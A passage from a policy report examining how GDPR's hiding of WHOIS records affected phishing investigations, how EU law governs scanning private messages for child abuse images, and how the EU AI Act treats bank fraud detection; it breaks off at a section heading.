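The surveys cannot show that more people fell victim to fraud. Among respondents who felt able to judge, 80% had seen malicious activity increase, but Weissinger and colleagues say they can't tell whether the hidden records caused the increase or crime was growing anyway.

Early counts showed no surge in spam. Recorded Future's *90 Days of GDPR* (2018) used Cisco's email statistics to show that spam fell from 370 billion messages on 1 May 2018 to 308 billion on 1 August, remaining about 85% of all email. New domain registrations also fell slightly, so spammers did not seem to be stockpiling names. The security writer Grooten (2018), in *Spam is mostly noise and that makes measuring it very difficult*, was not surprised and considered spam volume a poor measure.

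Phishing would be a better test of the law's effect, because phishers need convincing domains. The APWG's count of attacks fell from 263,538 in the first quarter of 2018 to 138,328 in the last, according to Domain Incite's *Phishing still on the decline, despite Whois privacy* (2019). But the APWG counts only detected attacks, so the count could fall while phishing grew if hidden records made detection harder. A brand-protection analysis published on CircleID (2019) found that abuse rose nearly 15% between the quarter before the change and the two quarters after.

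None of these comparisons has a control group, although .us domains could serve as one. The .us registry was still publishing owners' details at the end of 2019, in line with a 2005 US government decision. Researchers could compare phishing under .us and .com before and after May 2018. A larger rise under .com would be much better evidence of harm than any of these counts.

The effect may also be modest because criminals could already hide before 2018. An earlier study for ICANN found that 31.2% of phishers' domains used privacy or proxy services, which put substitute details in the public record. Aaron and colleagues found 63.1% in 2020, against 29.2% of domains generally. The GDPR may have contributed to this rise, since the large registrar NameCheap made its proxy service free in the month the law took effect. Criminals without a proxy could invent an identity, and the Internet Governance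 Project cites a 2013 study that found they avoided giving usable contact details with or without a proxy. The change therefore gave attackers little new anonymity, and mainly stopped investigators from using repeated false details to link domains.

*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined what draws phishers to particular registrars, using 14,474 domains that phishers had registered and used around the end of 2023. Each dollar off the registration price was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and registrars that let customers create accounts or buy domains automatically had about five times as many. Strict conditions on who may register were associated with 63% fewer. Free privacy services were available for 96.6% of the malicious registrations. These are correlations, but they suggest that registrars could deter phishers by checking customers at the time of sale,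 without publishing anyone's address.

### What the open records exposed

The old system also exposed honest owners to unwanted contact. In 2012, for *Empirically Measuring WHOIS Misuse*, Leontiadis and Christin registered 400 domains in the names of invented people whose contact details appeared only in WHOIS. Over six months, the published email addresses of 70.5% of the domains received spam. The researchers attributed 39 voicemails to the records, 30 from one company selling website advertising, and received four unwanted letters. None of the emails to the published addresses carried malware.

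One registrar's 25 domains received 80% of the spam. Its terms mentioned using customers' data for marketing, which may explain its high share. Hiding the public record would not stop a registrar from passing data on. Limits on bulk lookups helped, because the odds of receiving spam were 2.3 times higher without them. In a more recent year-long experiment with 66 domains, those with public details attracted significantly more spam than those with hidden details (dotmagazine, 2025).

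Experiments like these miss the worst risks, such as stalking, because the people in them are invented. Anyone who ran a website from home, such as a blogger with angry readers, had to publish a home address, give a false one or use a proxy service, which many registrars charged for. Leontiadis and Christin also mention fraudsters who copied owners' details to impersonate them. Aaron and colleagues could positively identify individuals as the owners of 4.7% of the domains in their sample, which would mean about ten million domains worldwide. Many of the owners they couldn't classify must be individuals too.

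The gain in privacy is real and widespread, but the rise in crime is unproven. On this evidence, hiding individuals' details did not do net harm. Hiding companies' details is harder to defend, because it hampered investigators and the law covers little of that information.

### Requests for hidden records

ICANN expected investigators to ask registrars for hidden data. Survey respondents reported that by 2021, 61% of requests took more than a week to answer, up from 36% in 2018. The company AppDetex made over 4,575 requests in six months and received owners' details for 10% of them.

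In November 2023 ICANN launched a trial service for requesting nonpublic domain registration data. Registrars could choose whether to join, and those taking part when the trial ended two years later managed 46% of the domains ICANN oversees. ICANN (2026) reports that users looked up more than 40,400 names and submitted just over 3,700 requests. Registrars approved 26% of the requests and denied 55%. They approved the rest in part or found that the requested data was already public. Murphy (2025) reported on Domain Incite, a site that covers the domain industry, that ten registrars left the trial in June 2025.

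Some denials were probably correct, since anyone can claim to be an investigator and nearly a third of the requests concerned intellectual property. Disclosure also depends on the quality of the request. OpenSRS (2026), a domain wholesaler with its own request system, disclosed data in response to 80% of the 118 requests it received early this year. This was its highest rate so far, which it credits to efforts to educate requesters.

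Even a higher approval rate would not restore the old method. The heaviest users of WHOIS looked up more than 10,000 records a day, several times the number of requests the trial handled in two years. Requests also can't identify most phishers. According to ICANN's *Enforcement of Non-Public Registration Data Disclosure Request Obligations*, registrars don't have to disclose the identities of customers behind proxy services, and Aaron and colleagues found nearly two thirds of phishing domains behind such services.

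In March 2026 ICANN's board declined to adopt a permanent access system its community had designed six years earlier, as CADE's *ICANN approves governance updates and key operational decisions* (2026) reported. The board's chair, Sinha (2026), wrote that the community now knew enough to take "a fresh look" at the plan.

Article 28 of NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate records and publish whatever is not personal data, which should make companies' details public again. They must also answer justified requests for specific records from "legitimate access seekers" within 72 hours and provide those records, according to the text on the NIS 2 Directive site. Member states have to write the directive into national law. Austria's National Council passed its version only in December 2025, to take effect on 1 October 2026, according to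 nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*.

A three-day response is much faster than a week-long one but slow for phishing. Most phishing domains in the sample that Aaron and colleagues studied went into use within three days of registration, and about 65% of the security specialists in the 2021 survey wanted a full answer within one day. NIS2 also covers only requests about particular domains, so an investigator can ask who owns a suspicious site but cannot ask for a list of every site with the same owner.

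### Lee's safe harbour

*From Asymmetry to Parity*, a 2025 white paper by Lee, proposes a safe harbour for defenders who use personal data and AI, which would protect them from liability if they met stated conditions. Lee says privacy protections matter and that he wants narrow exceptions that outsiders can audit. The GDPR's preamble already recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, and he wants that in the binding text. He would also extend American liability protection for companies that share information about threats, and align EU and American rules on what counts as a security purpose. Industry bodies would write a standard for handling data, and companies that met it would get the protection. His remaining proposals are supervised trials of defensive AI and better evidence for regulators about delays.

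His strongest examples involve companies that already hold the data. He has seen response teams take analysts off a live investigation to check data-transfer agreements, and companies delay sharing a warning because they weren't sure the recipient's country allowed it. He doesn't say how often either happens. Clear protection would help in such cases, and banks face similar doubts when they want to share data about suspected fraudsters.

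WHOIS is a weaker example for his proposal because the defender does not hold the missing data. A certified security company would still have to ask the registrar, which would still risk a fine for disclosing too much. The safe harbour would have to protect registrars that answer certified investigators in good faith, or the law would have to compel them to answer, as NIS2 does. His "hours to weeks" fits investigations that must wait for a registrar's reply, but not those that rely on technical data.

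Certified investigators could also get bulk access, which NIS2 does not provide, but that would put innocent owners at risk. A web designer may register 50 clients' domains with one email address. If intruders take over one of those sites, a detector that links domains by email could put all 50 on a blocklist. The standard should therefore require other evidence of abuse before anyone blocks a linked domain, and give owners a quick way to appeal.

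Lu and colleagues suggest a remedy that would need less trust. Registrars could replace each hidden detail with a fuzzy hash, a code that lets investigators judge how similar two entries are without seeing either. Investigators could again see that a phisher's 200 domains had a common buyer, without the public record naming anyone. The codes would need protection, such as a secret key, to stop anyone who knows an email address from finding every domain its owner has registered.

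Defenders can act on Lee's call for better evidence without new legislation. They could record when they asked for a domain's details, when the registrar replied, and how many people entered passwords on the site in the meantime. Eight years after the records were closed to the public, the main surveys are still based on investigators' impressions of the delay.

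## Scanning private messages for child abuse images in the EU

Nobody knows how much crime followed the closing of the domain records, because researchers had no consistent count from before and after. Message scanning is easier to study because companies that find child abuse images report them to one American organisation, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which counts the reports and passes them to police around the world. Companies have also lost their clear legal basis for scanning in the EU twice, from December 2020 to August 2021 and from April to July 2026. The defenders are the companies and the police, the attackers are people who share the images or approach children online, and the rule protects everyone else's private messages.

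### Matching and classifiers

To find known images, a company turns each picture into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of pictures that analysts have confirmed as abuse. Some hashes catch only exact copies, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA also catches cropped or resized ones. Nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) puts PhotoDNA's rate of false matches at no more than 1 in 50 billion. The figure comes from testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop the tool.

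Matching can't find a picture that no analyst has seen. To find new ones, companies use classifiers trained on labelled examples, which estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. Other classifiers look in text for signs of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust for sexual purposes. Classifiers make more mistakes than matching because interpreting a picture or conversation is harder than checking whether two pictures are the same.

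Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection tools, says its classifier can reach 99% precision, and the Commission equates this with wrongly flagging 0.1% of lawful files. The two figures match only where abuse images are fairly common, as they might be on a suspect's hard drive. LinkedIn processed about 24 million images and videos from the EU in 2024 and found one abuse image. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would have flagged about 24,000 lawful files, and almost all its flags would have been wrong because, as with bank fraud, the target is so rare.

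Three companies gave the Commission usable error rates, each calculated differently:

| Company | Method of detection | Errors, 2023 | Errors, 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Matching | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flags that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | All methods together | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of items acted on |
| Yubo, a social app | Classifiers | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action |

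Google's 0.54% means that reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 matches. Google divides by the number of matches, while Farid's estimate of 1 in 50 billion concerns all the pictures a company checks, nearly all of them lawful, so the two rates can't be compared directly. A lawful picture can also be correctly matched, if somebody has put it in the database. Meta's rate is a minimum because it leaves out every user who never appealed.

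### How privacy law came to cover chat apps

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 forbids companies to monitor communications without the users' consent. It originally covered services such as telephone networks. A 2018 law redefined communications services to include webmail, internet calls and messaging apps from 21 December 2020, because legislators wanted chat apps to keep messages as confidential as phone companies do. But the directive had no provision on detecting child abuse, so companies that had been scanning messages for child abuse images for years lost their legal basis for doing so that day.

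In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that allows companies to scan private messages but does not require them to, and in 2024 extended it to 3 April 2026. The current version appears in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). A company may report a match with a known image automatically, but a person must confirm a new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Companies must use the least intrusive technology available, assess its privacy risks beforehand, publish their error rates and give users a way to complain.

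Enforcement of the earlier version was weak. Only five companies sent the Commission reports for 2023 and 2024, and none showed that it had assessed the privacy risks or chosen the least intrusive technology.

### The first lapse

When the law changed in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning its European users' messages, while Google, Microsoft and a few others continued. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) records a fall of about 58% in reports concerning the EU until the exemption took effect. *EU Failure on Child Safety*, by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, says the fall took 18 weeks.

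The law is the most likely cause, because the fall began when the law changed and a very large reporter had just switched off its scanners. NCMEC's worldwide total rose from 21.7 million reports in 2020 to 29.3 million in 2021, so a general decline does not explain it. But one company's reading of the law probably accounted for most of the fall, and companies that read it differently continued to scan.

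Annual figures can hide the gap. Reports to the German federal criminal police, the BKA, rose from 55,635 in 2020 to 78,601 in 2021, although the exemption was not in force for seven months of 2021. The 2021 total includes reports of public social media posts, which the directive never protected, and reports from the five months after scanning became lawful again.

It is much harder to establish whether fewer reports meant fewer children protected, because many reports concern the same material. Facebook found that copies of six videos made up more than half of what it reported in October and November 2020, just before the lapse. Another report of a video that police have known about for years rarely leads them to the child, although it may lead them to someone who collects such videos.

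The Commission tried to count the children identified and concluded that nobody can calculate a total for the EU. Member states reported 22,473 for 2024, but 19,344 of these children were in Germany, whose statistics include abuse unrelated to the internet. Austria counts only children whom police identified through NCMEC reports. It found six in 2022, 13 in 2023 and six in 2024, when it received 18,276 reports.

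A rough estimate from Austria's figures is that police there would have failed to identify between two and five children if a seven-month lapse removed 58% of reports and the lost reports were as useful as the others. Austria has about 2% of the EU's population, so the figure for the whole EU might be between 100 and 250. The true number could be much lower, because the lost reports probably included many copies of the same videos. It could also be higher, because police may identify a child years after the report. The estimate leaves out the harm to victims whose pictures continue to circulate. The IWF says victims experience this circulation as a repetition of the abuse.

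### Reports fell again without a lapse

The biggest recent fall came while the exemption was in force. NCMEC's reports about the EU, counted by the type of service they came from, were:

| Source of the reports | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, messaging and email | 1,015,200 | 831,700 | 344,200 |
| Social media and online games | 325,800 | 351,700 | 393,500 |

Reports from messaging services dropped by 59% between 2023 and 2024, about as much as all EU reports had fallen in the first lapse. NCMEC attributes the drop partly to end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, so the company in between cannot scan it. Meta began encrypting Facebook Messenger by default in December 2023, and the number of abuse items it found among EU users fell from 3.6 million to 1.5 million the following year. In 2024 NCMEC also began letting companies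 combine reports about one viral picture, which may account for some of the drop in reports.

Meta therefore chose to give up much of its scanning while the law allowed it. Even a permanent exemption would not bring back the reports that this scanning produced.

### The second lapse, April to July 2026

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exemption to April 2028. The European Parliament offered August 2027 and wanted to limit scanning for new images and grooming. Its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* would have let companies look for these only after someone had reported a specific case. Negotiations with the member states' governments failed, and on 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

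Police expected to lose much of their information. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reported that the director of Europol, the EU's police agency, had expressed grave concerns. The BKA warned of a drastic fall in reports.

The exemption expired on 3 April. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*. They relied on their terms of service and on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This was legally risky, because EU legislators hold that ordinary data protection law has not been a sufficient basis for scanning messages since December 2020. The IWF argues that the law does not explicitly prohibit scanning without the exemption, while NCMEC announced that platforms were "no longer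 able" to do it.

For *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, Meister (2026) obtained monthly figures from the German government and the BKA. In June the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC, compared with an average of 562 a day in 2024. The numbers had fallen slightly, but the BKA said they often fluctuate and that it could not establish a concrete link to the end of the exemption. When the IWF later called for a permanent law, it cited the 58% fall of 2020 and gave no figure for 2026.

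The German figures support a narrower conclusion than Meister's claim that companies don't need the exemption: reports hold up when the largest companies keep scanning without it. If a court had ordered those companies to stop, the result might have looked more like 2020. The lapse also had less to affect, because messaging services' share of EU reports had fallen from 68% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, and most of the other reports came from services where the exemption matters less. Smaller companies without lawyers to defend them may have stopped scanning, but national totals would barely change.

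In July the governments sent Parliament a new text. Members voted 314 to 276 to reject it, but rejection at that stage needed an absolute majority of 360, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. Parliament did exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which the governments accepted on 23 July. The exemption took effect again on 31 July and runs until 3 April 2028.

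The EU intended the exemption to last only until it had a permanent law. In May 2022 the Commission proposed one that would have made scanning mandatory for platforms. The Star's *EU fails to agree on online monitoring to prevent child sex abuse* (2026) reports that Germany resisted and that the member states instead supported voluntary scanning with a permanent exemption. They settled on that position in November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. Negotiations with Parliament resumed in September 2026, according to the IWF.

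### Innocent people in the reports

BKA staff read each report from NCMEC and decide whether it describes a crime under German law. In 2024, 106,353 of 205,728 reports did and the other 48% did not, according to the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025).

The 48% is not the scanners' error rate, although opponents of scanning call these false reports. A company can correctly report a picture that is legal in Germany but breaks American law or the company's own rules, and the total also includes reports from social media. Still, each report in that 48% gave the police data about someone who, as far as the report showed, had committed no crime. These reports also took up the time of a police force that can't keep up with the number it receives, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*.

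The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained Irish police figures for 2020. Of 4,192 reports from NCMEC, police confirmed 852 (20%) as abuse material and found that 471 (11%) were not. The rest fell into neither group, so the 11% covers only proven mistakes and may understate the error rate. The council complained that police kept files on people they had cleared.

The best-known individual case comes from the United States, and Kashmir Hill reported it in the New York Times in August 2022. In February 2021 a San Francisco father, whom she called Mark, photographed an infection in his toddler's groin for a nurse who wanted pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers. Two days later Google closed his account, which held his email, contacts, family photos and phone service. Police obtained warrants for his data and investigated him. The investigator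 could not reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Police concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

The pictures were new, so a classifier must have found them, not a match against known images. The classifier was right that they showed a naked child, and a more accurate one would have flagged them too. Google was wrong about why Mark had taken them, which nobody could tell from the pictures alone, just as an AI company can't tell from the text of a request whether it comes from a defender. Google says that people check such flags, so human review did not save him either. An appeal that took a doctor's note or a police letter into account would have helped.

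Hill found a second father, in Houston, with almost the same story. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, and the European appeal figures are little help in estimating the number. Google received 216 appeals against suspensions in the EU in 2024 and restored 19 accounts. Meta restored about 1,800 of the roughly 76,900 items its users appealed over. The Commission drew no conclusion from these rates because companies did not explain why they had reversed their decisions.

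Police also make automated mistakes. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography over two legal YouTube videos, one of them a 1988 documentary about the composer Hans Zimmer. The BKA admitted the error after a journalist asked.

### Known images, new images and encrypted messages

Much of the dispute concerns classifiers. In a 2022 joint opinion on the proposed permanent law, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that scanning messages for grooming went beyond what was necessary and proportionate. They also warned that the proposal could lead to scanning nearly everyone's communications. Parliament took a similar position in March 2026, when it offered to allow general scanning only for known images.

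The IWF replies that every known image was once new, and somebody had to find it before analysts could add it to a database. It adds that people can now make abuse images with AI, and these match nothing in the database. NCMEC's reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Its EU-related grooming reports rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. These are reports, not confirmed cases, but if the rules allowed only matching against known images, scanning would miss the most useful finds, children whom police don't yet know about.

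However, classifiers expose more innocent people, even when the company reports none of them. At Yubo in 2024, about one flag in eight led to no action, meaning a moderator had looked at a user's content and found nothing that called for a response. That seems tolerable on an app for teenagers, where grooming is a serious risk, but it would be much harder to justify on an email service that adults use for everything.

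The Commission concedes that the data are insufficient to say definitively whether the exemption is proportionate, but says it sees no indication that it is disproportionate. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, objects in *Chat control evaluation report* that this argues from ignorance. He is right that missing evidence can't justify a permanent law. The Commission reasonably replies that the number of rescued children can't be the test, given what abuse does to each child. But legislators have to compare scanning with other uses of the same police time, and they need the numbers to do that.

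For encrypted messages, the IWF proposes "upload prevention", in which the phone checks a picture against a list of known abuse images before encrypting it. The IWF says this leaves the encryption intact. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), 14 security researchers, including Bruce Schneier, argued that checks on the phone defeat the purpose of encryption because someone other than the recipient can then learn what a message contains. They also warned that governments could add other material to the list and that offenders could alter pictures to avoid a match.

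The IWF says the tools "cannot" monitor political content and that trusted organisations maintain the lists under strict standards. But a matching program will find any picture whose code is on its list, so this assurance depends on the people who run the system. Nobody can turn a code back into a picture, which protects victims but also prevents users and other outsiders from checking what is on the list. Independent auditors with access to the original pictures could reduce the risk of misuse.

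Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat want legal certainty for voluntary scanning, and called the April lapse an "irresponsible failure". Signal, which encrypts all its messages, has said it would leave the EU if the law forced it to scan. The exemption now excludes any message to which encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Because of the words "will be", it appears not to protect upload prevention either.

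### Can offenders move to services that do not scan?

Offenders can avoid scanning easily and for free by using WhatsApp or Signal, which already encrypt every message. They also use hidden forums that no company scans. The Internet Watch Foundation found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one such forum in a month. These alternatives exist whether or not the EU allows scanning, so any lapse in that permission does less harm than it otherwise would.

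Many offenders nonetheless stay where companies scan. PhotoDNA has been in use for more than 15 years, and Meta still found 1.5 million abuse items among its EU users in 2024. Czechia, one of the few countries to list reports by company, received 11,857 from Instagram that year and 620 from WhatsApp. These counts don't measure how much abuse takes place on each service, because WhatsApp can't read messages and relies on other evidence, such as user reports.

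The IWF answers that every barrier stops some images from circulating. That is fair for known images, where the aim is partly to spare the victims, and blocking a picture on Instagram means one fewer copy even if someone shares it elsewhere. The argument is weaker for catching offenders. Those who know about scanning are the most likely to leave scanned services, so the reports increasingly concern careless people, including teenagers who don't realise that sharing a picture is a crime.

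Scanning for grooming is harder to evade than scanning private chats for images, although the technology is less accurate. An adult looking for children usually has to begin on a social network or in a game, where the company can read his messages, even if he later moves the conversation to an encrypted app. Companies' next reports to the Commission are due by 31 January 2027. If they separated grooming from images and listed how many flags of each kind led police to a child, legislators could judge the two kinds of scanning separately before the exemption expires in 2028.

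## Bank fraud detection and its exemption in the EU AI Act

Banks in the EU have to screen payments, whereas companies that scan private messages there do so by choice. The AI Act exempts financial fraud detection from its strictest duties, so banking shows how an exemption for defensive AI works and which rules still apply. Some of those rules restrain banks, while others push them to stop more payments.

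### How a bank decides to stop a payment

Suppose a customer who usually sends small sums to the same few people orders a €4,800 transfer to a stranger, late at night, from a phone the bank has no record of. The bank first checks that the order comes from her, usually by asking for two proofs of identity, such as a password and a code on a registered phone. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check that the payee's name matches the account number. The Bank of Portugal's service checked names for 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

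A model then compares the order with the customer's past behaviour. The EU's new Payment Services Regulation, in the text agreed by the Council of the European Union (2026) and Parliament, lists the data the model may use, including the account's history, the amount, the time, the payee, the device, the internet address, the customer's usual way of logging in, and warnings from other banks. The model turns this into a score, say 870 out of 1,000.

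Banks can set several thresholds. For example, a bank might release payments scoring below 600, ask the customer to confirm those between 600 and 800, hold those between 800 and 950 for staff to examine, and refuse any above 950. An instant euro transfer has to arrive within ten seconds, so the software must act on its own and staff can review the payment only afterwards.

Asking the customer to confirm a payment works well against a thief with a stolen password, but badly against a scammer who has persuaded her to pay, because she will say yes. A delay works better against the scammer because it gives her time to think or call a relative. Under the new regulation, a customer who raises her spending limit remotely will have to wait four hours before the higher limit applies. She can switch off the delay, but only after waiting out the current one.

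The payee's bank also has to check the payment before releasing the money. Arnal (2026), a researcher at the think tank CEPS, explains in *Sharing Fraud Intelligence Under the Payment Services Regulation* that each bank sees only half of the payment. The payer's bank knows its customer's habits, while the payee's bank can see when an account keeps receiving money from strangers and passing it on within minutes.

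### What fraud costs, and how much AI adds

Official European figures show that payment fraud losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002% of the value of all payments, according to the *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). Credit transfers accounted for €2.2 billion, and the EBA says customers bore about 85% of that, mainly because scammers had tricked them into paying.

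At the invented bank with 1,000 frauds per million payments, the system wrongly flagged 1% of honest payments, and about 8% of its flags were correct. If fraud also made up 0.002% of payments by number, there would be only 20 frauds per million, and about one in 550 of the same system's flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged only one honest payment in 10,000, about 15% of its flags would be correct. The true share by number is probably higher, because large company transfers raise the total value, but a bank still needs to wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of honest payments.

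British figures for 2025 suggest that the models catch unauthorised payments better than scams in which customers are persuaded to pay. Payment Expert (2026) reports, from data collected by the trade body UK Finance, that losses from unauthorised payments fell 5% to £703.4 million, while losses from these scams rose 19% to £576.4 million. The industry prevented a further £1.68 billion of fraud, described as 70p in every £1 attempted. That ratio leaves out the scam losses, and including them lowers it to about 57p.

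The best evidence on AI in internet crime comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints in the United States. Victims reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or 4.3% of the total.

The average AI-related complaint involved about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints, but this is weak evidence that AI makes scams more lucrative. Investment scams, which cost victims a great deal with or without AI, accounted for 71% of the AI-related losses. Without investment scams, the average is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

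The 4.3% figure probably understates how often criminals use AI, because many victims can't tell. The FBI makes this point about investment scams, where victims linked only $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses to AI. The figure could still overstate how much AI adds to losses, since some of these victims would have lost money to an ordinary scam. The bureau did not record the category in 2023 or 2024, so its figures can't show whether AI-related losses are growing.

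### What the AI Act exempts

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the purposes that make a system high-risk, and point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or gives them a credit score, except AI that detects financial fraud. Point 5(a), on public benefits, has no such exception, so a system that decides whether somebody should lose or repay a benefit is high-risk, including in welfare fraud cases.

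The exception does less for banks than its wording suggests, because the Annex III list is exhaustive and doesn't include scoring payments for fraud. A bank's payment monitoring would therefore escape the high-risk duties even without the exception. The exception matters mainly for tools that examine loan applications. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that spots forged identity cards and bank statements.

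| System | Treatment, by the Act and the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Judges whether a loan applicant can repay | High-risk |
| Detects forged documents in a loan application | Excepted |
| Scores payments for fraud | Not on the list |
| Looks for money laundering | Outside, unless linked to credit scoring |
| Sets the price of life or health insurance, with a built-in fraud check | High-risk |
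| Checks health insurance claims against databases | Usually outside |
| Decides who gets public benefits | High-risk |

The exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use, so a lender can't exempt its credit model by adding a fraud check. But the Commission's draft puts a fraud detector outside the high-risk category even when the lender uses its output to judge creditworthiness. A lender could turn down an applicant because the detector wrongly flagged her payslip as forged, and the Act would give her no right to an explanation. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission proposes treating linked components as one system if together they shape a decision, which might close this gap. The draft doesn't specify which passage prevails.

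The Act's preamble also treats defensive systems leniently. Recital 54 keeps biometric systems out of the high-risk category if they serve solely cybersecurity or data protection. Recital 55 says that components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Recital 58 excludes from the high-risk category systems that EU law provides for detecting fraud in financial services. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. The word "solely" in Recitals 54 and 55 also means that a product with a second use may lose this treatment.

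The exemption spares developers and banks a good deal of work. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and register it. A bank that deploys one must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs and assess its effect on people's rights. According to the Bank of Finland, deployers must also tell people about decisions the system makes or informs, and explain those decisions on request. Banks can meet some of these duties through the governance rules they already follow.

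These duties have not started. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. No European bank has yet had to meet them, even for credit scoring, so any claim that they handicap banks is a forecast. They can't explain the rise in European fraud in 2024, and American losses grew faster without an equivalent law.

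Colorado defined its fraud exemption differently from the EU. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, exempted anti-fraud technology unless it used face recognition or was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", such as one about financial services. An alert for a clerk to investigate would probably have been exempt, but a filter that closed accounts by itself might not have been. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before any duty applied, and reopened its terms, so the 2024 wording is not a reliable guide to what Colorado requires today.

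California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from January 2027. Businesses may omit details from their consumer notices that would weaken their defences against fraud. The rules don't apply to most bank customer records, because California's privacy law excludes personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Californian banks are therefore exempt mostly because of the data they hold, whereas the EU exemption depends on the purpose of the bank's tool.

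### Chatbots that waste scammers' time

Brian Williamson complained in CEPA's journal that the AI Act could undermine chatbots that keep scammers talking. One such chatbot is Daisy, which the British phone company O2 introduced in 2024. It plays a talkative grandmother on the phone so that fraudsters have less time for real victims. Daisy would be useless if it had to tell scammers it was an AI.

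Since August 2026, Article 50's chatbot rule has required developers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The rule exempts systems "authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences", provided there are safeguards for other people's rights. The exemption doesn't cover chatbots that the public uses to report crimes.

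A police force with a legal power to run such a chatbot can therefore keep quiet about it. Banks and phone companies are in a harder position, because a general wish to stop fraud is not obviously an authorisation by law. The new payments regulation may help phone companies, since it requires them to take technical measures to detect and prevent impersonation fraud on their networks. A company could argue that a decoy is one of these measures, but no court has ruled on this. The duty to disclose exists to inform human beings, so it does not protect a scammer who uses a chatbot for the call.

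Williamson has therefore found a real but small uncertainty for private companies. Chatbots that waste scammers' time are secondary to payment monitoring, which does not require talking to the scammer, and legislators could remove the uncertainty by naming banks and phone companies in the exception.

### The rules that still bind exempt systems

The AI Act's exception has no effect on the GDPR, the law that led registrars to hide domain owners' details. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Freezing the account that receives somebody's wages probably has such an effect, while holding one payment for an hour probably does not.

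A bank can still automate such a decision if its contract with the customer makes this necessary, if the customer has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise. Where the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can insist that a person review the decision. A bank that has a clerk approve whatever the score suggests may still be subject to these rules. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

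Governments considered this problem when they negotiated the payments regulation. Some reported that the rules on freezing money did not fit the GDPR well. In a later redraft circulated in the Council of the European Union, monitoring could only suspend a payment, and the bank would have to make further assessments before a final decision. This approach takes staff time but lets banks stop the money at once.

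Other rules give banks reasons to stop more payments. Under the agreed text, a bank must refund a payment if it can't show that both banks monitored it, unless the customer acted fraudulently. Banks will also have to refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, unless the bank has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence. The Portugal Brief notes that victims who pay someone posing as a relative or a police officer get no such refund.

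The Court of Justice of the European Union has added to the pressure on banks. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment first and pursue a grossly negligent customer afterwards. The only exception is when the bank reasonably suspects the customer of the fraud and tells the authorities. The case concerned a Polish customer who lost about €700 after typing her login details into a fake copy of her bank's website. The bank had refused a refund because she had been careless.

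Refunds protect victims, but they also change the threshold a bank chooses. A missed fraud of €5,000 may now cost the bank €5,000, while a wrongly held payment usually leads to a phone call and an annoyed customer. A bank that considers only its own losses will lower the threshold and stop more honest payments.

### What banks may tell each other

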